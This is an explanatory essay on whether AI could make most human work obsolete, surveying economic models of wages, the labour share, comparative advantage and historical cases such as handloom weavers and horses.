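# Whether artificial intelligence could make nearly all human economic, cultural and political activity obsolete

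## What the claim says and what it would take for it to be true

The claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) could make human activity obsolete because machines would take over mental and physical work in general. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and the people who had done them moved to other work. When spinning machines spread through the British cotton trade in the late eighteenth century, many former spinners became weavers. If machines could do the other work too, people would have no work to move to, and economies, and perhaps cultures and governments, could run without most of the people in them. Economists have argued over versions of this claim for two hundred years, often misunderstanding each other because "obsolete" can mean at least four different things.

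### Four meanings of "obsolete"

The plainest meaning is that machines can do the work. The economists Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, write this as a condition on production. Let F(ℓ, m) be the output that an economy gets from an amount of labour ℓ and an amount of machinery m. Machines are perfect substitutes for labour if, however much labour you take away, some extra quantity of machinery Δm makes good the loss:

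F(0, m + Δm) ≥ F(ℓ, m)

Price does not come into it. A machine that replaced one nurse at a cost of a billion dollars would pass.

Korinek and Juelfs separately require that the extra machinery cost less than the workers need to live on, or Δm < c₀ℓ, where c₀ is one worker's subsistence and a unit of machinery costs one. This is a harder test than beating today's wage. A machine that undercuts the going wage limits what anybody can earn at that job, but people can still accept the lower pay. Labour becomes "economically redundant" only when that limit drops below the cost of staying alive. If replacing a worker costs $1 billion at first, subsistence is $1,000 and the cost of the machine halves every two years, this would take about forty years. Halving every two years is a generous assumption for machines with motors and joints.

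Wages can fall below subsistence even if machines can never do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which a worker has to press the on-switch every morning. Labour is essential in that economy, but so little of it is needed that the market wage can still settle below subsistence.

A third meaning is loss of influence, in which people no longer have much say over what the economy produces or what the state does. Whether people have influence depends only partly on whether their work is needed. Cotton goods made up 42% of British exports in 1814–1816, and the trade depended on its weavers. Yet the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) point out in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that fewer than one in ten British men could vote at the time, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. Today, pensioners who do no paid work can still vote.

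People might also stop wanting to take part. Machines have played better chess than any human for decades, but people still play and watch it. Korinek and Juelfs allow for workers who would work for no pay because they like the structure or sense of purpose. John Maynard Keynes's worry about how people would fill their leisure concerns this possibility, as does much of the argument about art.

Suppose a tutoring program explains fractions better than a primary-school teacher and marks homework in a second, for pennies. The program can then do that part of her job, and for less money. Keeping a class of thirty children safe is harder. A robot might manage it but cost more than her salary, in which case the school would keep her. She might or might not lose political influence. She would keep her vote, but a strike would lose most of its force once lessons could continue without her. If the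 school let her go, she might still want to teach a free Saturday class, and children might want to attend.

### Jobs, tasks and supply chains

Economists prefer to count tasks because, as in the teacher's case, a job is a bundle of tasks and machines usually take over some of them. Alex Imas, an economist who directs work on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a doctor in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, a conversation with the podcaster Patel. The doctor fills out insurance documents, calls drug companies and sees patients. A machine could take over every task except delivering the diagnosis and offering support, and there would still be a job called "doctor" if patients would pay extra for a person to do those two things. The number of doctors would depend on how many more visits people want once visits are cheap.

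Full automation requires much more than replacing the workers in one workplace. It means that machines can produce every good and service, and everything that goes into making them, without human labour. By that standard, nobody has fully automated anything yet. In the same conversation with Patel, the economist Philip Trammell gave the example of American computers and electronics. He said that if you trace them back through the supply chain, including the making of the machines that made them, only about half of their value goes to owners of capital, and the rest pays for human work.

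Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all economically valuable work, would meet the standard if it were also plentiful. Some writers define AGI more narrowly. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines it as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Plumbers could all keep their jobs after that kind of AGI arrived, because their work is also physical.

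### Hammers and hands

How more machines affect pay depends on whether people and machines are complements, which make each other more valuable, or substitutes, which replace each other. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, explains the difference with hammers and hands. A third hammer is not much use to somebody with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one is worth less, while hands become scarce and their price rises. On this account, the rich could go on accumulating machines for two centuries and push wages up by doing so. But if hammers could swing themselves, one more would be about as useful as the last, however many there were, and hands would no longer be scarce.

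Trammell and Korinek write the extreme case as a sum:

Y = AK + BL

Total output is Y = AK + BL, where K machines each have productivity A and L workers each have productivity B. If the machines make 40 and the workers make 60, the workers earn 60% of the total. If the number of machines then grows until they make 540, the workers still earn 60, but their share falls to 10%. That share approaches zero as the number of machines keeps growing.

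Labour's share of income can collapse without pay falling. Pay rises along with output if machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, but it can fall if owners shift capital from equipment for human workers into robots. This is why Trammell and Korinek are confident about labour's share under full automation but quite unsure about wages.

### The labour share

Economists call that 60% the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, land and firms. The real figure has stayed near 60% for a very long time, even as steam power, electricity and computers spread. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, recalls that Keynes in 1939 called this stability "a bit of a miracle" and that Nicholas Kaldor later treated it as a basic fact about economic growth. Robert Solow suspected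 the stability was an optical illusion. Trammell finds it unsurprising, because if production needs both labour and capital, spending on the two will tend to stay in proportion, as it does for left and right shoes.

The official US series for labor's share of income ran at 61–65% from the 1950s through the 1990s and then dropped to 56–58%, according to Conversable Economist's *behind declining labor share of income* (2018). Karabarbounis finds a fall of about 5 percentage points in the United States between 1929 and 2022, to the lowest level since the Great Depression, and about 6 points worldwide since 1980. He attributes the decline mainly to technology but says that other economists do not necessarily agree.

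Labour's share of income is hard to measure, partly because it isn't always clear what counts as pay. An Uber driver's earnings are partly a wage and partly a return on the car, and statisticians have to guess the split. Research spending is a bigger problem. American statisticians used to treat it as a business expense and now treat it as investment, which adds to measured income, and all of the addition goes to capital. The adjustment has grown over time because intellectual property rose from 8% of US investment in 1947 to 26% in 2013, according to the World Economic Forum's *Is the US labour share as constant as we thought?* (2016). Under the new method, labour's share starts to decline in 1947, in the middle of the period when it was famously thought to be constant. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng conclude in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (2018)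 that the change of method accounts for the whole American decline. Imas similarly told Patel that the share has never fallen if the accounting method is held constant.

The dispute over labor's share of income concerns only a few percentage points. If machines had begun to make all human work worthless, that share would be falling toward zero, and none of these series shows anything close to that. But a steady share in the past doesn't prove much about machines that can replace every kind of worker, because such machines have never existed.

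### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, was at first optimistic about machinery, and the cotton trade supported that view. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 by 1795. The machines replaced spinners but complemented the work of weavers, who suddenly had plenty of cheap yarn and earned very well. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' prosperity probably shaped Ricardo's early view, and that their misery twenty years later probably changed it.

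In 1821 David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In his example, an employer has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 to pay workers. Each year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the employer has half the workers build a machine. He ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is exactly as rich as he would have been without it. But after he takes his £2,000 profit from the goods, he has only £5,500 for the next year's wages instead of £13,000. More than half the workers lose their jobs, and because his profit is the same, the employer has no reason to object.

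The Edinburgh economist J. R. McCulloch, until then a disciple of Ricardo, objected that output could not shrink without prices rising, and that nobody installs a machine that makes goods more expensive. Ricardo replied in a letter of 30 June 1821 that whatever happened to the price, there would be less cloth and no more of anything else. He then described the extreme case, in a compact statement of the modern claim. If machinery could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour", and only people who could buy or hire a machine could consume anything.

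He was right about the weavers' distress, but it took a different form from the one in his example, because their pay fell before their jobs disappeared. According to figures assembled by Acemoglu and Johnson, the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, while their weekly pay fell from 240 old pence to 99 and its buying power more than halved. Power looms can hardly be the whole explanation, since Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Weaving was also easy to learn, and a great many people had taken it up during the good years.

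Ricardo partly foresaw what came next, though critics usually say he missed it. As Imas told Patel, machine-made goods became cheap, people spent the money they had left over on services, and this spending created new jobs as work moved out of farms and factories. US employment among people of prime working age is now close to the record high it reached in 2000. Ricardo said in the same chapter that lower prices and higher profits would lead to more hiring of servants and to new savings, which could in time restore the demand for labour. McCulloch put more emphasis on such effects. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019) recounts that he argued in 1821 that falling prices would raise demand and that the extra production would re-employ displaced workers.

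Ricardo could imagine more jobs for footmen, but not how numerous and strange the new jobs would be. Korinek and Juelfs cite research finding that 63.5% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Ricardo's pessimism holds up better on timing. Acemoglu and Johnson date the first important wave of new tasks to the railways of the 1830s, but say that such tasks became widespread after about 1850, by which time a weaver who was thirty in 1806 would have been seventy-four.

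### Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was badly wrong about the date, and the line is now a standard example of hype. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, went back to the original passage, in which Simon was talking about what machines could do "technologically". "Economically", he expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage: manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of unscripted problem-solving, and services that require meeting face to face.

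Simon had already separated the question of whether machines can do the work from the question of whether it is cheaper to use them, and his list has proved far more accurate than his predicted date. Trammell and Korinek, in their 2025 revision, still describe progress in robotics as slower than progress in cognitive work.

The weak point in his argument is its reliance on comparative advantage, the principle from trade theory that even a country worse at producing everything can gain by specialising in whatever it is least bad at. The principle implies that people will have work, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs observe that trade theory takes a country's workers as given, however little they earn, and does not consider whether their work covers the cost of supporting them. An employer choosing between a worker and a machine does consider that cost. Handloom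 weavers in 1820, for example, had plenty of work, but it paid poorly.

### Where the positions part

The field is now divided among five positions. The first is that machines will do nearly all work for less than a person needs to live on, so people will no longer be able to earn a living from wages. The second is that people will keep working, perhaps for decent pay, but growth will come from computing capacity and their work will add almost nothing to it. The third, which Imas presents as a scenario more than a forecast, is that machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend their money on things they value because a person provides them. Fourth, Acemoglu and Johnson expect work to change, and think workers will gain if firms create new tasks for them and workers have enough power to claim a share of the proceeds. The fifth, gradual disempowerment, is more about power than pay. It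 holds that once the economy and the state can do without people, people will slowly lose their influence over both, even if they stay comfortable.

Most of these positions are compatible with machines one day being able to do the work. They differ on whether people will keep finding tasks at which their labour is worth a living wage, and on what a much richer public would buy. If the public never stops wanting new machine-made goods, its taste for human company may do little to support labour's share of income. The positions also differ on whether people's political influence depends on their being needed. Trammell thinks democracy could survive after human labour stops being useful, given some deliberate effort to keep power widely spread. A critic replying beneath the essay thinks people's influence over the state, which they have through elections, the threat of revolt and staffing its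 offices and army, would weaken at roughly the same time as their share of income fell.

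## The view that machines will replace nearly all work

People who expect AI to make most workers unprofitable to employ generally accept that earlier machines did not. Korinek and Stiglitz (2019) recall in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that machines took over much of people's physical labour in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and that computers later took over much standardised data processing. Both times, large areas of work remained that only people could do.

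In *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) call thinking the "last bastion". They define worker-replacing technology as machines that do a worker's job instead of making the worker better at it. If such machines could think, displaced workers would have no other work to move to. Korinek and Stiglitz name people according to how much they expect of the technology, so "techno-pessimists" see AI as just another wave of automation, while "techno-optimists" expect it to make human labour redundant.

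People have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and a machine that matched all of them could do any job a person could do, including jobs nobody has thought of yet. This answers the usual objection that growth creates new kinds of jobs. A cotton spinner who lost her work to a spinning machine could learn to weave because that machine couldn't weave, but a machine with every human ability could do her new job too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. This new job consists of familiar tasks, such as deciding what you want, writing it down, reading and judging the result, and perhaps trying again. Trammell and Korinek similarly suggest that most office professions are specialised versions of what people once called a scribe or a philosopher.

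This argument is more convincing about how far automation will eventually go than about how soon. Trammell and Korinek warn that people who extrapolate from lists of today's tasks may badly underestimate how far away full automation is, because new and often harder tasks keep appearing.

### From lower wages to no living wage

Korinek and Juelfs divide the worry into three concerns, each worse than the last. The mildest is labour-saving progress, in which total pay falls while output rises. This doesn't require AGI. They cite research finding that the real wages of less-educated American workers stagnated or fell in recent decades, and that automation caused most of the decline.

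Their other two concerns are perfect substitution and economic redundancy. When a machine can do a job, its cost limits what a person can earn doing that job, and the limit falls as machines get cheaper. For two centuries workers escaped this limit by moving to jobs that no machine could do, but perfect substitution would leave no such jobs.

Critics often say this view rests on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work to go round. Korinek and Juelfs agree that this is a fallacy. Surplus workers push wages down until somebody finds it worthwhile to hire them, but the resulting wage may not buy enough food.

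Another objection is that businesses need customers, so an economy that paid no wages would stop functioning. But people could spend income from property or benefits, and machines could also produce goods for other machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, raise a more serious problem. Workers' savings help pay for new machines, so if automation cuts wages too quickly, the money for further automation could run short. This stops being a problem once the income from existing machines produces enough savings to pay for new ones, a point they call "automation breakaway".

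### Why wages could rise first and then collapse

Korinek and Suh's model splits all work into tiny, unchanging tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs for each. This ranking differs from the one most people would give. A computer adds two numbers in a single operation, while a human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over rough ground feels effortless to a person but takes a machine a lot of computation.

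As chips and software improve, a frontier moves up the ranking. Machines or people can do any task below the frontier, and only people can do the tasks above it. Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor replacement for doing less of another. Firms therefore spread their machinery over the tasks below the frontier and put their workers on the rest. Labour stays scarce, and a worker earns more than a unit of machinery, as long as

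K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of machinery, L is the number of workers and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. In other words, each automated task must have more machinery than each remaining task has labour.

Suppose there are ten units of machinery for every worker, and count what a worker could make with no automation as 1. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily one can replace another, is 0.5, where zero would mean not at all. Korinek and Suh's formulas then give these results:

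| Share of tasks automated | Machinery per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

Automation helps workers at first, because plentiful machinery takes over tasks that were holding up production and workers concentrate on the rest. Once more than about 70% of tasks are automated, workers are crowded into so few tasks that an extra hour of work adds less and less. At 91%, an extra worker is worth exactly as much as an extra unit of machinery, and the wage has fallen by almost four-fifths from its peak, even though 9% of tasks still need a person.

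Wages drop more suddenly when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, Korinek and Suh find that wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then fall by about 85%. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence against this view, which makes it hard to test before wages collapse.

All of this holds the amount of machinery fixed. In reality, owners would reinvest their profits, and more machinery per worker would postpone the fall in wages. With a hundred units per worker instead of ten, workers would not lose their advantage until 99% of tasks were automated. Wages can keep growing if there is no upper limit to how difficult tasks can be and automation advances slowly enough relative to investment. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, wages grow forever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and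 they grow fastest at 9%. These figures should not be read as a forecast, because the illustration has a fully automated economy growing at 18% a year.

Korinek and Suh simulate four futures, each starting with about 61% of tasks automated. In the first, there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year. Output grows at about 2% a year and wages roughly keep up. In the next two, task difficulty has a limit, which machines reach in either twenty years or five, the range that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, gave for AGI in 2023. In the twenty-year case, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year case, they collapse after about three years. In the last future, a burst of automation is followed by a long tail of tasks that machines can't do. Wages collapse there too, but start to recover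 around year nine, once investment has caught up.

A government could prevent the collapse by holding automation back. In the twenty-year case, it would have to start in about year fourteen. Wages would keep growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of what it could have.

The model has a single wage, so it doesn't show differences between workers. In an extension where some people can do harder tasks than others, a shrinking group of top workers earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls to the machine's level. Edhan and Hellman likewise find that total pay can shrink because fewer jobs need people, while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises, so the people still in work might notice very little.

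How far wages would fall is much less certain than the model suggests. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argues that Korinek and Suh get their low final wage from an arbitrary choice about which parameter to hold fixed as machines become perfect substitutes. Holding a different parameter fixed could give almost any final wage. Korinek seems to accept this, since his later paper with Trammell makes the same criticism. Both still consider it a robust result that further automation would raise wages at first. They also say that wages could fall later, but today's data are not enough to predict how far.

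### More workers on the same land

Trammell compares the arrival of robots to immigration. If a country's population doubles and its stock of factories, roads and tools doubles too, there is no obvious reason for wages to change. The economist Pascual Restrepo has a model in which average wages are higher after AGI than before it. Wages would fall below subsistence only if something stopped the rest of the economy from keeping up with the new workers.

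Barnett (2025) suggests in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that limited land and energy could push wages down. As an illustration, suppose land and energy are fixed and output is 100 × √N, where N is the number of workers, each with their own equipment. A person needs 1 unit of output to live. With 100 people, output is 1,000 and one more worker adds about 5, so the wage in a competitive market is about 5. If 9,900 equally productive machine workers join them, output rises to 10,000, but one more worker adds only about 0.5. The wage falls to that level, which is half of what a person needs to live.

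If all the workers were human, hunger would stop their number from growing beyond 2,500, the point at which the wage is 1. Machines need no food, so if a machine worker uses only 0.1 units of output in energy and repairs, it is profitable to keep adding them until there are 250,000 workers and the wage is 0.1. The economy is then fifty times richer than at the start, but wages are one-fiftieth of what they were. The extra income goes to the owners of the land, energy and machines.

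This example exaggerates the fall in wages, because the square root gives half of all income to land and energy. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources below 5% and see no sign of it rising appreciably. If the share stayed at 5% and equipment grew along with the workforce, the workforce would have to become about a million times larger to halve the wage. A doubling of productivity would cancel that out. They also note that humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth.

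Barnett answers that productivity can't keep doubling forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply it by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is hard to dispute, but an argument about the next 30,000 years does little to support a prediction about this century. The danger would come sooner if resources were hard to replace, because their share of income would then rise as machines multiplied.

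In the shorter run, Barnett worries more about a shortage of equipment. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a huge amount of planning and permits. The number of machine workers could therefore grow much faster than the supply of equipment they need. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents at once. But these agents cannot yet do every kind of work, and AI might also speed up construction and research.

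Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred. Trammell thinks Barnett may be putting too much weight on scarce resources, but is in some ways more pessimistic, because wages can fall even when nothing is scarce. If robots become a better investment than tools for people, owners will stop buying the tools. In a simple model of this, where equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages fall unless technology for human workers improves at least half as fast as robots do.

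Barnett later wrote a more cheerful essay, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), with two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour. They expect trillions of digital workers and robots, and say wages will probably collapse, possibly below subsistence. They welcome this future because they think most people will live very well on investments and government payments. They also have a commercial interest in it, and the essay ends with a job advertisement.

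### What comparative advantage guarantees

The most common reassurance is based on comparative advantage, the principle that led Simon to expect that people would keep some jobs. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a master weaver who is twice as fast as the apprentice at everything. The apprentice still has a job winding bobbins, because every hour the master spends on bobbins is an hour not spent weaving.

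The apprentice winds the bobbins because the master's time is limited. If a second master cost less than feeding the apprentice, the workshop would have the second master do it instead. Raising and training a person takes about twenty years, while software can be copied in minutes.

*Learning more from horse employment history* gives a numerical example. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If a farmer has three acres to plough and gives one of them to the horse, the horse's whole contribution is the extra 10 ton-miles that the tractor then has time to haul.

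Suppose a horse hauls 10 ton-miles a day and costs 80 cents a day to keep. When hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns a dollar a day and is worth keeping. Once tractors are common and hauling pays only 5 cents, it earns 50 cents and the farmer gets rid of it. Its comparative advantage has not changed, but its earnings no longer cover its keep.

### What happened to the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in 1966 that workers might be replaced by machines, as horses were. His critics point out that this hasn't happened, but both sides usually overlook that machines were good for horses for a long time.

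Some people expected canals to make many horses unnecessary, because a horse could pull about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, but traffic grew. Railways then cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine in early 1830 to one by 1833. Passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, however, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Albrecht reports in *You are not a horse* that the horse population of the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. A writer in 1900 could have cited a century of failed predictions that horses would become unnecessary.

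By 1960, American farms had only about 3 million horses and mules. Tractors took decades to replace them. Early tractors were enormous and could not work among growing crops, and in 1940 most farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed only slowed the decline of horses.

*What about the horses* (Tabarrok 2025) gives several reasons why people should do better than horses did. Engines beat horses by about the same margin at every task, whereas AI might do the work of a thousand programmers but only two economists. If so, people can specialise in what AI is relatively bad at, and more AI will raise how much each person can produce. Unlike horses, people can also use new tools, and they own the machines, so they can spend the proceeds on each other's work.

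The argument from uneven abilities is probably the weakest of these defences. Tabarrok concedes that the price of what people make could fall faster than their productivity rises. Several readers replied that engines were never perfect substitutes for horses, which steer themselves, find their own food and recover from minor injuries. Horses were still replaced, because factories could always make more engines. The argument about tools is better, though it only helps people if somebody keeps making tools for them. Ownership is the clearest difference between people and horses, since horses didn't own or buy anything.

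Horses did not vanish. Trammell and Korinek observe that total spending on them has risen and fallen with technology and taste without heading to zero. The horse comparison shows that a century of rising demand for a kind of worker does not guarantee that the demand will last. It doesn't show whether AI will raise demand for human workers, as canals did for horses, or replace them, as engines did.

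### Is there a hardest task?

In Korinek and Suh's model, whether machines replace nearly all work depends on how difficult human work can get. The argument for an upper limit is that human brains are finite. Korinek and Juelfs cite an estimate that matching a brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, given the right software. The fastest known supercomputer in 2022 could do more than 10¹⁸. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

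These figures make it likely that some program could do everything a brain does, but they don't show that anybody knows how to write or train it, so such a program could still be a long way off. Machines might also remain unable to take over some tasks for reasons other than difficulty, such as laws that require a human judge.

Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, hoped that people could escape the limit by using AI to become more capable and keep taking on harder tasks. Trammell replied that the better such work pays, the more someone stands to gain by automating it, and Nottingham conceded that this seemed basically right. So even if there is no hardest task, wages are safe only if automation stays slow, and high wages give people a reason to speed it up.

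The same incentive applies to physical work. Korinek and Suh think that much of the difficulty of building a useful robot is the computation needed to control it, so advances in AI should eventually make it possible to automate manual jobs too. They seem to understate the hardware problem somewhat, because software costs almost nothing to copy but every robot needs its own motors, joints and batteries. In Tabarrok's worst case, AI stops getting smarter and robots catch up. Fairly expensive robots of ordinary intelligence could then replace a great many workers without making the world much richer.

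Robots don't have to become cheap to replace people, however. Suppose a robot that can do any human job costs $1 million, and its owner needs 10% of that a year to cover wear and a normal profit. Ignoring electricity, buying one saves money once a worker costs more than $100,000 a year. As the economy grows, wages will eventually reach that level even if robots never improve. They would then stop rising at $100,000, which is far above subsistence. For that limit to fall to $1,000 a year, the figure Korinek and Juelfs use for subsistence, the robot's price would have to fall to $10,000.

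## The view that human work survives but stops mattering to growth

A worker can keep a job that a machine could do if the machine is worth more elsewhere. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo builds a theory of the long run on this idea in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work and that computing capacity will keep growing. He concludes that people will still earn wages, possibly higher than before, but that their work will hardly affect how fast the economy grows and their share of its income will shrink towards zero.

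Restrepo discloses on the paper's title page that he has sat on the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, since May 2025. Anyone can check the proofs of his results, so any bias would be more likely to show in his assumptions.

### Work that growth depends on

In Restrepo's model, either people or computers can do each kind of work, and matching a unit of human work takes a fixed amount of compute, meaning computing capacity. If people put in L units of work, computers devote Q units of compute to it and each unit of work takes α units of compute to match, the amount that gets done is

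X = L + Q/α

For physical work, Q also covers the energy that machines need. The figure α can be enormous. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that equals the best in the world, knows its patient perfectly and never gets tired. Running it might take a huge amount of compute, but he doubts that patients who had it would still insist on a human. He treats the lack of a human touch as something machines can make up for, given enough compute.

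AGI in this model is the knowledge of how to turn compute into every kind of work. An economy could have that knowledge and still lack the compute to use it everywhere. Restrepo also assumes that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing forever unless the amount of that work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. His examples are feeding and sheltering people, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, decision-making, delivery, policing and defence. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and says academic economics may be another.

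The condition about price is demanding. In the formula that economists most often use to combine tasks, which Korinek and Suh also used, an hour of any task becomes ever more valuable as everything else becomes plentiful, so every task is a bottleneck. Live music is supplementary only if people who keep getting richer at some point stop being willing to pay more for a concert. The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss this condition in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about the paper. Fradkin takes it to mean that people eventually have enough, since the world needs only so many live performances.

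Fradkin also thinks "bottleneck" is the wrong word for what Restrepo describes. Most people use it for a small step that holds up a process because AI can't do it yet, such as giving the AI a bank account number. Restrepo means large, permanent needs, and he expects machines to meet all of them.

### Twenty people and a growing computer

A small example shows where the main results come from. Suppose every meal takes one unit of farming and one unit of delivery, and a person can do one unit of either in an hour. Without machines, twenty people make 10 meals an hour, or half a meal each.

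Now suppose AGI arrives. Machines need 1 unit of compute to do a unit of farming and 3 to do a unit of delivery, so a meal takes them 4 units. With 400 units of compute, they can make 100 meals an hour without people. People are most useful in delivery, where each person frees 3 units of compute, enough for three-quarters of a meal. Their work raises output to 115 meals an hour. In a competitive market, each person earns 0.75 meals an hour, 50% more than before.

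Machines have to do both the farming and the delivery if output is to grow. Comparative advantage might seem to imply that they should leave delivery to people, but twenty people can deliver only 20 meals an hour, which would cap output however much compute the economy had. Restrepo proves more generally that machines eventually do every bottleneck task, though people may carry on alongside. In his conference slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, he asks what good plenty of bread would be without wine. He also points out that Ricardo's theory of trade never ruled out machines doing both jobs, because a large enough country can end up making both goods.

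If compute then grows to 4 million units, machines make a million meals an hour. The twenty people still add 15 meals and earn 0.75 meals each, but their share of output has fallen from 13% to 0.0015%. If they all stopped working, output would fall by 15 meals in a million, which is what the paper's title means.

When every kind of work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's general formula is

Y = A(Q + H)

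where Y is output, Q is the economy's compute, H is all human skill measured in the compute needed to match it, and A is the output that one unit of compute produces. Before AGI, more machinery made each worker more productive. Afterwards the two simply add up, as in Trammell and Korinek's extreme case, and a worker's wage is A times the compute that the worker saves.

Supplementary work pays no better. Suppose some of the twenty people sing, and matching an hour of their singing would take 12 units of compute, enough to make three meals. If singers earn two meals an hour, nobody will divert compute from meals to songs. Somebody would if their pay rose above three, so singers can keep the work to themselves only while they earn no more than that.

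Press coverage has made this view sound more definite than it is. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, says that most work isn't important enough to bother replacing. Restrepo raises the possibility that machines will never take over much of today's work, but he proves only that people may keep some supplementary work. They would keep it because enough people would do it cheaply that compute would be more valuable elsewhere.

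Fradkin doubts that people could add anything to bottleneck work. He asks what a human would do in an automated chip factory, given that workers need food. In the model, an hour of human work always saves some compute, but a person might slow down a very fast production line, leaving only supplementary jobs. A positive wage also may not be enough to live on, as Barnett's example of crowded land showed.

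Human scientists would lose their importance to growth too. In the growth models that Restrepo extends, technology improves only as fast as the number of researchers allows, which ties long-run growth to population. Once machines can do research, output grows at the rate

g × (1 + 1/β)

where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, output grows by 40% a year, even with a shrinking population. Growth does not explode to infinity, because that would need an explosion of compute. But Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If AI research made chips much easier to produce, g itself would rise.

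### How soon labour's share could fall

In this model, labour's share of income can never exceed

H / (Q + H)

which is human compute divided by all compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. If 8 billion people manage 10¹⁷ each, H is 8 × 10²⁶. He puts the capacity of existing computers at about 10²¹, and cites a guess that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

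His figure for today is already out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 equalled about 20 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so together the chips could perform around 4 × 10²² a second. The dates in this table are calculated from that total. In one column, compute triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025, and in the other it grows by 29% a year, the pace implied by Restrepo's figures for 1980 to 2007.

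| Machine compute (operations per second) | Ceiling on labour's share | Date if compute triples yearly | Date at 29% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 99.9999% | already passed | already passed |
| 4 × 10²² | 99.995% | end of 2025 | end of 2025 |
| 8 × 10²⁶ | 50% | about 2035 | about 2065 |
| 10²⁸ | 7% | about 2037 | about 2075 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.08% | about 2041 | about 2093 |

The ceiling on labour's share hardly moves for years and then drops fast. It falls from 90% to 10% as machine compute grows 81-fold, which takes four years if compute triples each year. Labour's actual share is near 60%, so the ceiling has no effect until machines have about two-thirds as much compute as people. A steady labour share in the early 2030s would therefore not be evidence against the model.

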